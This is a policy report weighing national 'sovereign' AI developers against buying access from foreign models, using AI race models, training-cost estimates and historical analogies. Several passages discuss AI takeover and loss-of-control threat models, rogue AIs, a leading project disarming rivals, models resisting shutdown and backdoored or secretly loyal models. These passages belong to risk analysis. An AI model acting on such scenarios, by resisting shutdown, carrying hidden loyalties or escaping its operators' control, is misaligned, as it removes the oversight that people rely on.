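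A simple calculation shows how much could depend on that number. Suppose merging removed a fifth of the risk of AI takeover, added five percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and both outcomes were equally bad. Someone who put takeover risk at 10% would gain two points of safety from merging and lose five. Someone who put it at 50% would gain ten and lose five, and should favour the merger. (Hadshar and Davidson would dispute the first assumption, since they don't think merging would reduce takeover risk by much.)

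They think a project's quality matters more than the number of projects. A single accountable project could be better than several badly regulated ones. One compromise would limit a central project to basic training and safety tests, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them.

### From American rivals to middle powers

Hadshar and Davidson mostly mean "American" when they write "Western". They explain in a footnote that they expect AGI too soon for any developer outside the United States and China to be a plausible contender. Their argument for keeping the leading American companies separate doesn't show that adding Mistral or LG would help, because a merger removes rivals that can match each other, while a new national developer usually can't match any of them.

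To extend the argument to middle powers, supporters need to show that a weaker developer can still help restrain a stronger one. Exposing malpractice is the most promising case, because testing a frontier model takes skilled people and access to the model, but far less computing than building one. A weaker model can also preserve different values, as long as people find it good enough to use. Ending a leader's monopoly on a decisive capability is much harder, because a rival needs that capability too. Containing a captured developer is hard for the same reason.

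Supporters also need a reason to prefer a foreign developer to another American one. The reason is that a Canadian or Japanese company answers to a different government, which makes it a more independent centre of power even if its model is worse.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. By the same reasoning, if total revenue is R and each developer spends F on training, the market can support at most R/F equal competitors. A state can pay for one more, but that developer depends on a budget that a new government could cut, and it has to attract users from companies that are already ahead.

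The extension also has a drawback. According to the same footnote, having developers outside the United States would make a merger more harmful, because the merger would destroy more independent power. But it would also increase the merger's benefits, because governments find it harder to regulate a race that crosses borders. The independence that makes a foreign developer valuable as a check on the US government also puts it beyond the reach of US safety rules.

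### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio's 2023 proposal calls for many developers in many countries, but they would be very different from Humain or Mistral. He wanted several democracies to support independent non-profit laboratories whose sole purpose would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs. Rogue AIs are powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, either because someone directs them to or because their operators have lost control. He reasoned that people facing an attacker smarter than any human would need AI of similar ability on their side.

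The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret from the public so that attackers couldn't plan around them, but would share discoveries with each other. If one of them accidentally created a rogue AI, the others could oppose it with systems at least as capable. An umbrella organisation would pool some of the money and computing power, set safety standards and coordinate with a global body that included countries outside the group. Bengio suggested a link to the United Nations to keep power from concentrating in a few rich countries.

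Bengio's *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* calls for non-profit, non-governmental laboratories with a democratic and international mandate. He rejected commercial ownership because investors want market share, and a company chasing it would hide discoveries from its competitors and might neglect safety. He also rejected government control, even though governments would provide most of the money, because officials might use the technology against foreign rivals or domestic opponents. The laboratories' rules would forbid them from seeking military or economic dominance.

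National champions fail most of these tests. The Saudi state controls Humain, Mistral must satisfy private investors, and South Korea's teams compete for a government prize instead of sharing their discoveries. Switzerland's Apertus comes closer because public research institutions run it, but its openness conflicts with Bengio's demand for secrecy. People who cite Bengio in support of a national champion are using his concern about concentration without accepting the safeguards he attached to it.

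The proposal has difficulties. Governments that pay for a laboratory can threaten to stop paying, so formal independence may do little to protect it from their pressure. Secrecy also weakens one of the main benefits of having rivals, since outsiders couldn't inspect the work. The laboratories could inspect each other, but members of a small group that shares funding and secrets may hesitate to embarrass one another.

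Bengio's later writing moves further from national competition. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three kinds of catastrophe: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Adding developers might reduce the concentration of power but worsen the chaos. He wants the world to manage transformative AI as a global public good, in everyone's interest. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), he also argued against leaving it solely to markets or geopolitical rivalry. He still wants middle powers to build AI, but together, and in The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*, he urges Canada to join like-minded democracies or face domination by the United States, China and their technology companies.

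### When many developers still leave power concentrated

Ten developers disperse power only while their abilities stay roughly comparable. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress note, describes how one could leave the rest behind. The first project to build AGI decides whom its systems obey, and by default they obey the project's own governing board. The project uses those systems for AI research, which produces better systems that do the research even faster. This feedback loop is known as an intelligence explosion. If it runs far enough, the project has superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, before anyone else does. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries' militaries and sabotage competing projects. Nobody could force it to share its power, though it might choose to.

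In a fast enough takeoff (the jump from AGI to superintelligence), even a close follower might be too weak to check the leader. If capability doubles every d months, a leader L months ahead is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. A six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is a year, but 64 times as capable if it is one month. A national developer could therefore stay six months behind and still become unable to compete as progress speeds up.

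How much power the leader gains depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how little the leader needs from outsiders. Forethought admits that nobody knows any of these. Progress could run into bottlenecks, and competitors could catch up before the leader gained much from being first. Other countries might also threaten war or withhold parts for chip manufacturing to make the leader hand over its model. A private company would find world domination especially difficult because its own government could take over the company.

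Leads have been short so far, judging by how quickly OpenAI claimed to match Mythos Preview. That is decent evidence against a decisive lead today, but weak evidence about a period when AI systems do most AI research. Slower progress would give national developers time to improve and governments time to respond. In a fast takeoff, when the world would most need a check, a trailing developer would be nearly useless as one.

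Hadshar and Davidson suggest rules to stop the leading developer from getting too far ahead. Outsiders could oversee how it trains and uses its systems. The law could require it to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell rivals the parameters of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing used for its best one. They think such rules could make a decisive lead very unlikely. But the developer's own government would have to enforce them, and it might prefer to keep the advantage. Forethought's 2026 note favours a different response, a project that several democracies govern together, though it claims only that this scenario strengthens the case for one.

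Collusion can also make a large group of developers a weaker check on power than their number suggests. Companies could agree to keep their best systems off the market, or to stay silent about each other's secret loyalties. A textbook economic model suggests that such agreements are harder to sustain with more developers. Suppose n identical companies share a yearly monopoly profit M equally, and any company that undercuts the others earns all of M for one year and nothing afterwards. The agreement holds only if each company values next year's profit at no less than 1 − 1/n of this year's. That is 50% for two companies and 90% for ten, so a larger cartel needs more patient members. The model may not fit state-owned developers, which may care more about pleasing an ally than about profit. Two governments with a security pact could keep their developers colluding long after a commercial cartel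 would have collapsed.

Dependence on one supplier or government undermines the argument even if every developer is honest and competitive, as the June restrictions on both Anthropic and OpenAI showed. The earlier calculation assumed that developers fail independently. If there is also a probability c that a shared supplier or government stops all of them at once, the chance of losing every developer becomes c + (1 − c)pⁿ. With c at 5% and p at 10%, that chance is about 6% with two developers and just over 5% with five, and adding more cannot bring it below 5%.

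The three teams remaining in South Korea's AI model contest compete hard with each other, but all of them use Nvidia chips that the contest supplies. If deliveries stopped, all three would struggle to train better models. A fourth team would face the same shortage, so spending money on a second source of chips would probably do more for Korea's independence than funding another team.

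## The case that more developers make a disaster likelier

A fourth Korean team using the same chips as the other three would add little independence but would be one more team that could cause a serious accident. People who want fewer developers also think newcomers make existing developers less careful, because companies that fear losing spend less time on safety. A developer deciding whether to speed up considers only its own losses, even though speeding up endangers everyone.

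### Separate chances of disaster

Suppose each developer has the same probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance that none of n developers causes a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5% (an invented figure), the risk is 5% with one developer, about 10% with two and about 23% with five. A sixth would add nearly 4 percentage points.

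If Bengio is wrong and nobody can contain a rogue system, four careful developers are no help against a careless fifth.

Real developers' failures are probably correlated. Developers hire from the same universities, use similar training methods and sometimes build on each other's models, as Humain did with MiniMax's. If every serious failure came from a flaw that all developers shared, five developers would be as risky as one, at 5%. In a middle case, there is a 2.5% chance that a shared flaw makes them all fail, and each developer has a further 2.5% chance of failing by itself. Each developer's risk is still about 5%, but the chance that at least one of the five fails is 1 − 0.975⁶, or about 14%.

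This does little to help the case for having many developers. If a fifth developer adds hardly any risk because it is so similar to the others, it will probably share their blind spots and be a poor check on them. Similarity may also make each developer more dangerous. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that companies are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are closely correlated.

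The formula also uses the same value of p for every developer. A developer two years behind the frontier presumably has a lower p than the leader, though how much lower depends on what trailing models can do. And p may rise as more developers join, if competition makes all of them less careful.

### Racing for first place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that effect. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

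A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by Δ and chooses safety s. To overtake, the second team has to make up the whole gap by skipping precautions, which means dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

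s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that won't tempt the second team to try to overtake it, which is s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With e = 0.5 and two teams at 0.9 and 0.7, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to, say, 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth nearly 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 for losing. When the leader's safety is 0.4, winning and losing are both worth 0.2 to the second team, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

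A third team at 0.8 would halve the lead and cut the leader's safety to 0.2, raising the chance of disaster to 80%. A third team at 0.3 would change nothing, because even without any precautions it would score 0.3, below the leader's 0.5.

In this model, a national developer adds danger only if it reaches the top two. If South Korea met its target of 95% of the leading models' performance while two American companies stayed ahead of it, its arrival would have no effect. A newcomer could even make the race safer by getting far ahead. For example, a newcomer at 1.2 would lead the team at 0.9 by 0.3 and choose a safety level of 0.6.

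To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than skipping precautions. They also vary what the teams know about each other. With e = 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
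| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win a five-team race. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that merging teams usually helps and that splitting them would help only in very specific situations.

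### Information, luck and enmity

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when developers know least about where they stand. Knowledge of rivals is particularly dangerous when skill matters a lot, because a leader may learn that a rival is close behind. This is a problem for people who want national developers to test frontier models and publish the results, since the leaders would also learn from those results how close their rivals are.

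Later work makes this less worrying. In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races in which a small lead only improves the odds. Information about rivals then has two opposing effects. Competitors that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close cut more corners.

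*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of their work, reports that if small leads decide the race, it is more dangerous for developers to know their rivals' capabilities than to know only their own. When luck plays a larger part, knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race safer. Luck would matter little if AI progress came mostly from buying more chips, and more if it depended on unpredictable research ideas.

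Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The team at 0.3 was harmless only because of that assumption. The race becomes more dangerous once the losers' precautions count too, because the losers tend to be weaker teams that take more risks, and because each team relies on the others to be careful. A national developer with no hope of winning could therefore still add danger.

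The risk depends on who the rivals are as well as how many there are. With a lead of 0.2, the leader in the 2013 model is completely safe if enmity (e) is 0.2, but has a safety level of only 0.2 if e is 1. Two hostile governments would probably mind losing to each other far more than two companies in California would. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that an American race against China could weaken safety practices until humanity loses control of AI. They also think that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Canada and Japan are American allies, so a developer in either country might add less enmity than a Chinese one, although national pride could make even friendly governments hate losing.

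Developers can lower the stakes by sharing the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. Suppose the promise covers half the profits, and developers value a donated dollar 80% as much as one they keep. Effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader with a 0.2 lead raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. That improvement is larger than the harm from the third team at 0.8, so a well-designed promise could matter more than one extra competitor, but only if everyone trusts the winner to pay.

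### Danger that every developer shares

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines developers' speed instead of their precautions. Gan's model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer during this period destroys every developer's business. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI models more capable.

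Developing AI more slowly gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer. Gan adds up these effects to find how much danger one more month of delay removes. A developer's "hurdle" is the smallest reduction in danger that would lead it to accept the extra month.

A common rule that slowed every developer equally would have a hurdle of r, the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. A developer acting alone has a higher hurdle for two reasons. If there are N developers and one causes a catastrophe, it counts only its own loss, which is 1/N of the total, and this turns r into N·r. Delay would also reduce its chance of winning the commercial prize for leading the industry. The full hurdle is

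N·r + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a developer's odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month and fits κ at 0.075. With a prize worth three times each developer's other business, the results are as follows.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
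|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would spend half their compute on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at that speed is 25% rather than 75%, the hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3% to 1.7%. That is still almost seven times the hurdle under a common rule, but a common rule would then remove only 21 percentage points of risk, compared with 69. The model also holds safety spending constant and ignores what developers earn from customers along the way.

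The rising hurdle also depends on Gan's assumption that the industry's total danger at a given pace is the same however many developers there are, so an extra developer does harm only by making the others race harder. In an alternative version, each developer adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. The hurdle then peaks at three developers and falls to about 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A developer with more rivals has a smaller chance at the same prize, so it gains less from a head start and spends less on capability research. Total risk still rises because there are more developers. Gan finds this in every case from one to five developers but doesn't claim that it always holds.

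The race would slow sharply if developers published every capability finding immediately, because they would all advance together and none could get a head start. Each developer's research would also bring forward the same danger and the same profits for everyone. Each developer's hurdle would fall to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

Current open-weight releases fall far short of publishing everything. Developers release the models after a delay and keep much of their research private, so the first developer keeps some of its advantage. Gan leaves out foreign rivals that could use the published findings, which is a large omission when the developers are national. Gan also counts only the risk of misalignment, but publishing everything could make misuse easier.

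### Dividing the same resources

Gan assumes that each new developer has its own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among companies that must choose between speed and safety. In this model, having more companies means a larger share of the pool goes to speed, which raises the risk of what the paper calls "doom".

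A national developer probably falls between these two cases. South Korea's public funding doesn't reduce OpenAI's budget, but South Korean developers and OpenAI both need chips from TSMC's factories. While those factories are at full capacity, each chip that goes to a South Korean developer leaves one fewer for American companies.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that companies expect to gain from reaching AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that they do this "because other firms are racing." A company that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

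*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe hurts every developer equally, so the danger cancels out of each one's decision about when to release its AI, and even a far worse catastrophe wouldn't make anyone wait. The developers in Gan's model do respond to danger, because slowing down reduces the part they cause themselves. Fear of disaster can therefore restrain a developer that thinks its own choices affect the risk, but not one that thinks a rival will cause the same disaster anyway.

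In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer companies than the critical number and raises it when there are more. Dziuda says that when there are few companies, extra support can give each one room to work on safety as well as capability. Subsidising an existing developer could therefore be safer than using the same money to create another.

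### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also push developers towards safety, which people call a race to the top. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that profit can reward safe development if customers demand it or companies fear costly regulation. A bank choosing between two similar models would avoid the one that had leaked account numbers, and with a third supplier it could be more selective.

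Competition makes developers safer only if customers can see a failure and it hurts them enough to leave. A bank can't easily tell whether a model would resist being shut down, and most of the damage from a global disaster would fall on other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that healthy competition has not prevented the spread of addictive content and the algorithms that recommend it. The comparison is imperfect, because advertisers paid for many of those services while users got them free. A health ministry that pays for its own AI could demand better, but it would mostly demand protection for its own patients, and a developer could provide that while still taking risks with its next model.

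Competition doesn't always make companies rush. Choi and colleagues find that companies may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments, and that too few may enter as a result. A national developer might reasonably let an American company discover the problems with a new kind of model first. Waiting is most attractive when coming second is only a small disadvantage, whereas Gan, like Armstrong and colleagues, studies races with a large reward for winning.

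Safety spending doesn't fully offset the danger of speed. In September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary promise of safety controls and outside audits that sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan tests what could happen if such promises led three racing developers to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute. They would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, because greater safety makes speed less dangerous. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the same safety spending under a common rule would bring it down to about 4%.

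For middle powers, the most promising version of this reply is a public developer that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" improves outcomes in some circumstances. If one developer convincingly commits to going slowly, its rivals have less to fear from it and should slow down too. UChicago Harris mentions Switzerland as a country pursuing something similar. South Korea's contest is hard to describe as cautious, because its target is to nearly match the frontier.

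Gan is less optimistic about how far caution spreads. If one of three developers cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. This would lower the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Caution spreads even less in a larger field. With five developers, a small slowdown by one would lead the others to speed up unless the prize was worth more than 15 times each developer's other business.

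Even a cautious newcomer can push rivals to cut safety unless they believe it will stay cautious. In the 2013 example, a third team with a capability of 0.8 halved the leader's safety because it might skip precautions to win. If everyone knew that it would always choose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, too low to threaten anyone, and the leader could keep its own safety at 0.4. A government could write such a promise into the developer's charter and let foreign inspectors check compliance, but a later government might repeal the charter as soon as winning looked possible.

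## The case for buying access instead of building national models

A country that doesn't train its own models doesn't have to keep a developer cautious, and it can spend the money on something else. Critics think most national models are symbolic, giving a government something to announce but little power or protection. They would rather the government paid for secure access to the best foreign models, help for hospitals and companies to use them, and domestic data centres that can run them. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* gives this criticism some support. It finds that many sovereign AI efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

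In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht shares the fear of many supporters of national models that companies, ministries and armies could lose to rivals whose AI is only slightly better. He therefore thinks a responsible middle power needs frontier AI. But he also thinks no middle power can build it, so they have to import it.

Some who favour buying access don't think a country needs the best models. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that models near the frontier are good enough for the overwhelming majority of uses, including manufacturing and healthcare. If so, a free open-weight model may be enough, and neither a national model nor a special deal with an American company is worth much. If Leicht is right that a country does need the best models, access to them is very valuable and losing it would be just as harmful.

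### What one treasury could pay

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, roughly a doubling every year.

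Woodward and Rogoyski expect single training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If a run costs $1 billion that year and the cost then rises 2.4-fold each year, it reaches $2.4 billion in 2028, $5.8 billion in 2029 and $13.8 billion in 2030. Those four runs would cost $23 billion together, or $15 billion if the cost only doubles each year. At the faster growth rate, the $1.2 billion budget for India's entire AI programme would cover the first run and less than a tenth of the second. The developer also needs a cluster to train on. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of one with 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, though that figure rests partly on a consultancy's estimates.

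A rich country could find $1 billion for something it considered vital, but it would struggle to find a larger sum every year for a model whose potential customers have better options. A leading company, by contrast, can recover its costs from users and investors.

Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing by 2030, £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that invests in domestic firms, and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan. These commitments may overlap, so they total at most £3.6 billion, or about $4.8 billion, over several years. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round in May 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the company's spending on compute is growing fourfold each year. Britain's neighbours spend even less than Britain. Stanford HAI counts $1.6 billion in British public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, compared with $505 million in Germany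 and $320 million in France.

The gap in hardware is even wider. SK Telecom, one of the three teams left in South Korea's contest, trained its A.X K1 model on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, has about 550,000 newer chips at one site. If it could use them all for one training run, it could repeat SK Telecom's in under five hours.

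Staying slightly behind the frontier is much cheaper than matching it. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching a year-old frontier model takes about 2.8 times (2^(12/8)) less compute than the original did. If the cost of a frontier run also grows 2.4 times a year, matching a year-old model costs 1/(2.8 × 2.4), or about 15%, of today's run, and matching a two-year-old model costs about 2%. For a $1 billion frontier run, those shares are roughly $150 million and $22 million, excluding staff and failed experiments.

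However, that 15% becomes a larger sum as the total bill grows. On the same assumptions, staying one year behind would cost about $2 billion a run by 2030. Leicht doubts that followers can keep this up, because they would spend more every year while most of the revenue may go to the leaders.

Leicht worries even more about how slowly a national model programme would fail. A government that has spent a few hundred million and keeps hearing good news will wait another year before admitting the money was wasted, and meanwhile it may neglect to negotiate access to better models. It may also push its own ministries to use the national product. Leicht complains that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of meetings logging into a domestic video service that doesn't work, then switch to a phone call. He would give national champions only limited support, and never at the expense of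 imports.

### What stays foreign

A country that pays all this still doesn't get a fully national model. CNAS tracks 184 government-backed AI projects, and more than three-fifths of them disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. Of the 25 model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Even with its €20 billion network of "AI Factories", the European Union will probably still depend on American cloud companies, according to Chatham House.

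More countries are now training models from scratch. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) puts such efforts at about 40% of all national model projects, a new high. But all of these models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

Some national models are more than symbolic. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. The canton gave up general ability it had no use for to get the control it needed.

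### Defending a country with weaker AI

Leicht expects attackers to have nearly the best AI, whether they steal it, bypass its safeguards or download an open-weight model. A country that defends itself with something weaker would accept what he calls a security deficit. Hostile users can get hold of leading models. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations.

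Tests of Kimi K3 give a rough idea of how far national models trail the leading American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment in which Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so in six or seven. Most national models are much smaller than Kimi K3, so a ministry relying on one would probably be further behind.

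But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. For an ordinary foreign customer, the same models would refuse some requests, including useful defensive ones. Standard access therefore doesn't provide the full advantage, and a national cyber agency would need special terms. Much of its routine work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model.

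### Sovereignty as a product

Some of the loudest advocates of sovereign AI are companies that sell it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models, which often come from the same American suppliers whose power worried governments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says every country needs sovereign AI, and has criticised Britain for lacking its own infrastructure. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) calls that criticism "somewhat self-serving", because Nvidia would almost certainly supply most of the chips.

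Yew and colleagues compare these companies to the foreign oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Aramco, then American-owned, called its business in Saudi Arabia a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the modern nation. This helped it keep the support of the monarchy, which it needed for access to the oil. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company responded to disputes over profits with complicated royalty formulas, which shifted the debate from who should control the oil to how royalties should be calculated.

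The oil companies also trained local workers to operate their machines but kept most engineering and research elsewhere, so producing countries still depended on foreign expertise after they nationalised their oil. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk in India, where Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers. Developers who learn one company's tools may find it hard to switch to another's, and a commercial licence for Nvidia's software starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much research and skill a supplier leaves in the country, as Aramco now does with its own suppliers.

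They admit the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to extract a resource and AI companies claim to bring one. Buyers of AI access are also in a weaker position than Saudi Arabia was. It could eventually take over Aramco because the oil lay under Saudi soil, but a foreign government can't nationalise a model that runs on a server in Virginia.

The charge of self-interest also applies to imports. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) explains that the US government is supporting exports of bundled American chips, cloud services and models, and Leicht co-wrote a report on how it might do so. A country that buys access sends money to many of the same companies. The history of oil is therefore more useful for judging a contract than for deciding whether to build or buy.

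### A layered alternative

Woodward and Rogoyski propose several protections so that losing a supplier would make services worse but wouldn't stop them. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Layer | What the country does | Cost | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Negotiates published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies | No estimate | Sudden cut-offs |
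| Domestic inference (running finished models at home) | Builds data centres for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of foreign-hosted models |
| Open-weight fallback | Stores models locally, adapts them and rehearses switching to them | Under $10 million to adapt each model | Loss of foreign-hosted models; neglect of local languages |
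| Pooled regional capacity | Shares supercomputers with other countries | No estimate | Small national budgets |
| Talent and testing | Trains people to evaluate, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Buying systems it can't judge |
| Basic cyber resilience | Patches software, protects passwords and monitors networks | No estimate | Most current attacks |

The layers with a price cost less in total than one frontier training run, but they wouldn't protect a whole economy. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for each installation of Kimi K3, so the 768 chips in South Korea's contest in early 2026 could host only 12 installations. That might be enough for some ministries and power companies, but probably not for every office in the country.

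Leicht divides the risks of importing AI into price rises, rationing and a complete cut-off. Buying from several suppliers protects against price rises. Rationing is harder to avoid, because a supplier that is short of chips may serve its own country first, and countries cannot stockpile AI capability as they can oil. Domestic data centres would reduce this risk. For a complete cut-off, he suggests secure machines for national security work and a developer behind the frontier, such as Mistral, that European allies could share as a fallback, as long as they did not treat it as a frontier developer.

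Chatham House calls a similar approach "informed dependence". A country that aligns with a superpower should get the terms in writing, keep enough technical skill to evaluate what it receives, and remain able to leave the arrangement.

### If access stops

The June 2026 cut-off showed how little an ordinary contract protects a foreign customer. A government that grants access as a favour can also withhold it, and *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay defending national models, predicts that access will become a diplomatic tool. The essay cites reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the government on a trip to Japan that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos.

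Open-weight models may not remain a dependable alternative. The essay notes that Alibaba kept the parameters of two recent Qwen models private and warns that Chinese models could contain backdoors. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models.

Models already stored in the country would keep working but become outdated. A national developer is therefore worth its cost as a fallback only if it can beat the best open-weight model the country is willing to use. That is very hard if the country is willing to use Kimi K3. A defence ministry that refuses to run Chinese models has fewer alternatives, so it has a better reason to pay for a national model.

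Countries that only buy AI may also lose the skill to judge it. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to combat aircraft, where a country that can't design and build its own always relies on a foreign partner. But Britain's AI Security Institute could help test Kimi K3 even though Britain has no frontier developer.

That depends on keeping good researchers, who may leave a country that gives them nothing ambitious to work on. Chatham House says that Google's purchase of the British company DeepMind in 2014 started a steady flow of talented people to the United States. Training a modest model like Apertus could keep some of those skills at home for a small fraction of the cost of trying to match the most advanced models.

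### South Korea's steel

Economists say a country has a comparative advantage in whatever it can produce at the lowest cost relative to the other things it could make. By that standard, middle powers should leave AI models to the United States and China. *Against Comparative Advantage* answers with the history of POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to favour machinery over steel, because the country had no iron ore reserves and Japan, its largest nearby market, already had the world's most efficient producer. The US Export-Import Bank then refused POSCO a loan.

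South Korea went ahead anyway. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer, and by 1985 its production costs were two-thirds below those of US Steel. The essay concludes that countries can create an advantage through investment, which economists call dynamic comparative advantage. Its author worked on a British taskforce that took the opposite view, deciding that a national "BritGPT" would be a poor use of public money.

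POSCO's success shows that expert forecasts can be badly wrong, but the essay doesn't count the state-backed steelworks that failed, so we can't tell from it how often such bets succeed.

Steel was also a much steadier target. A tonne of good steel stayed useful while POSCO learned to make it more cheaply, but a model that matches today's frontier will be behind within months. POSCO took 12 years to go from rejection to world leadership. If the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4 times a year for that long, a $1 billion run would become one costing more than $36 trillion. Nobody could pay that, so growth has to slow at some point. There is little sign of a slowdown yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put the growth of frontier training compute at five times a year.

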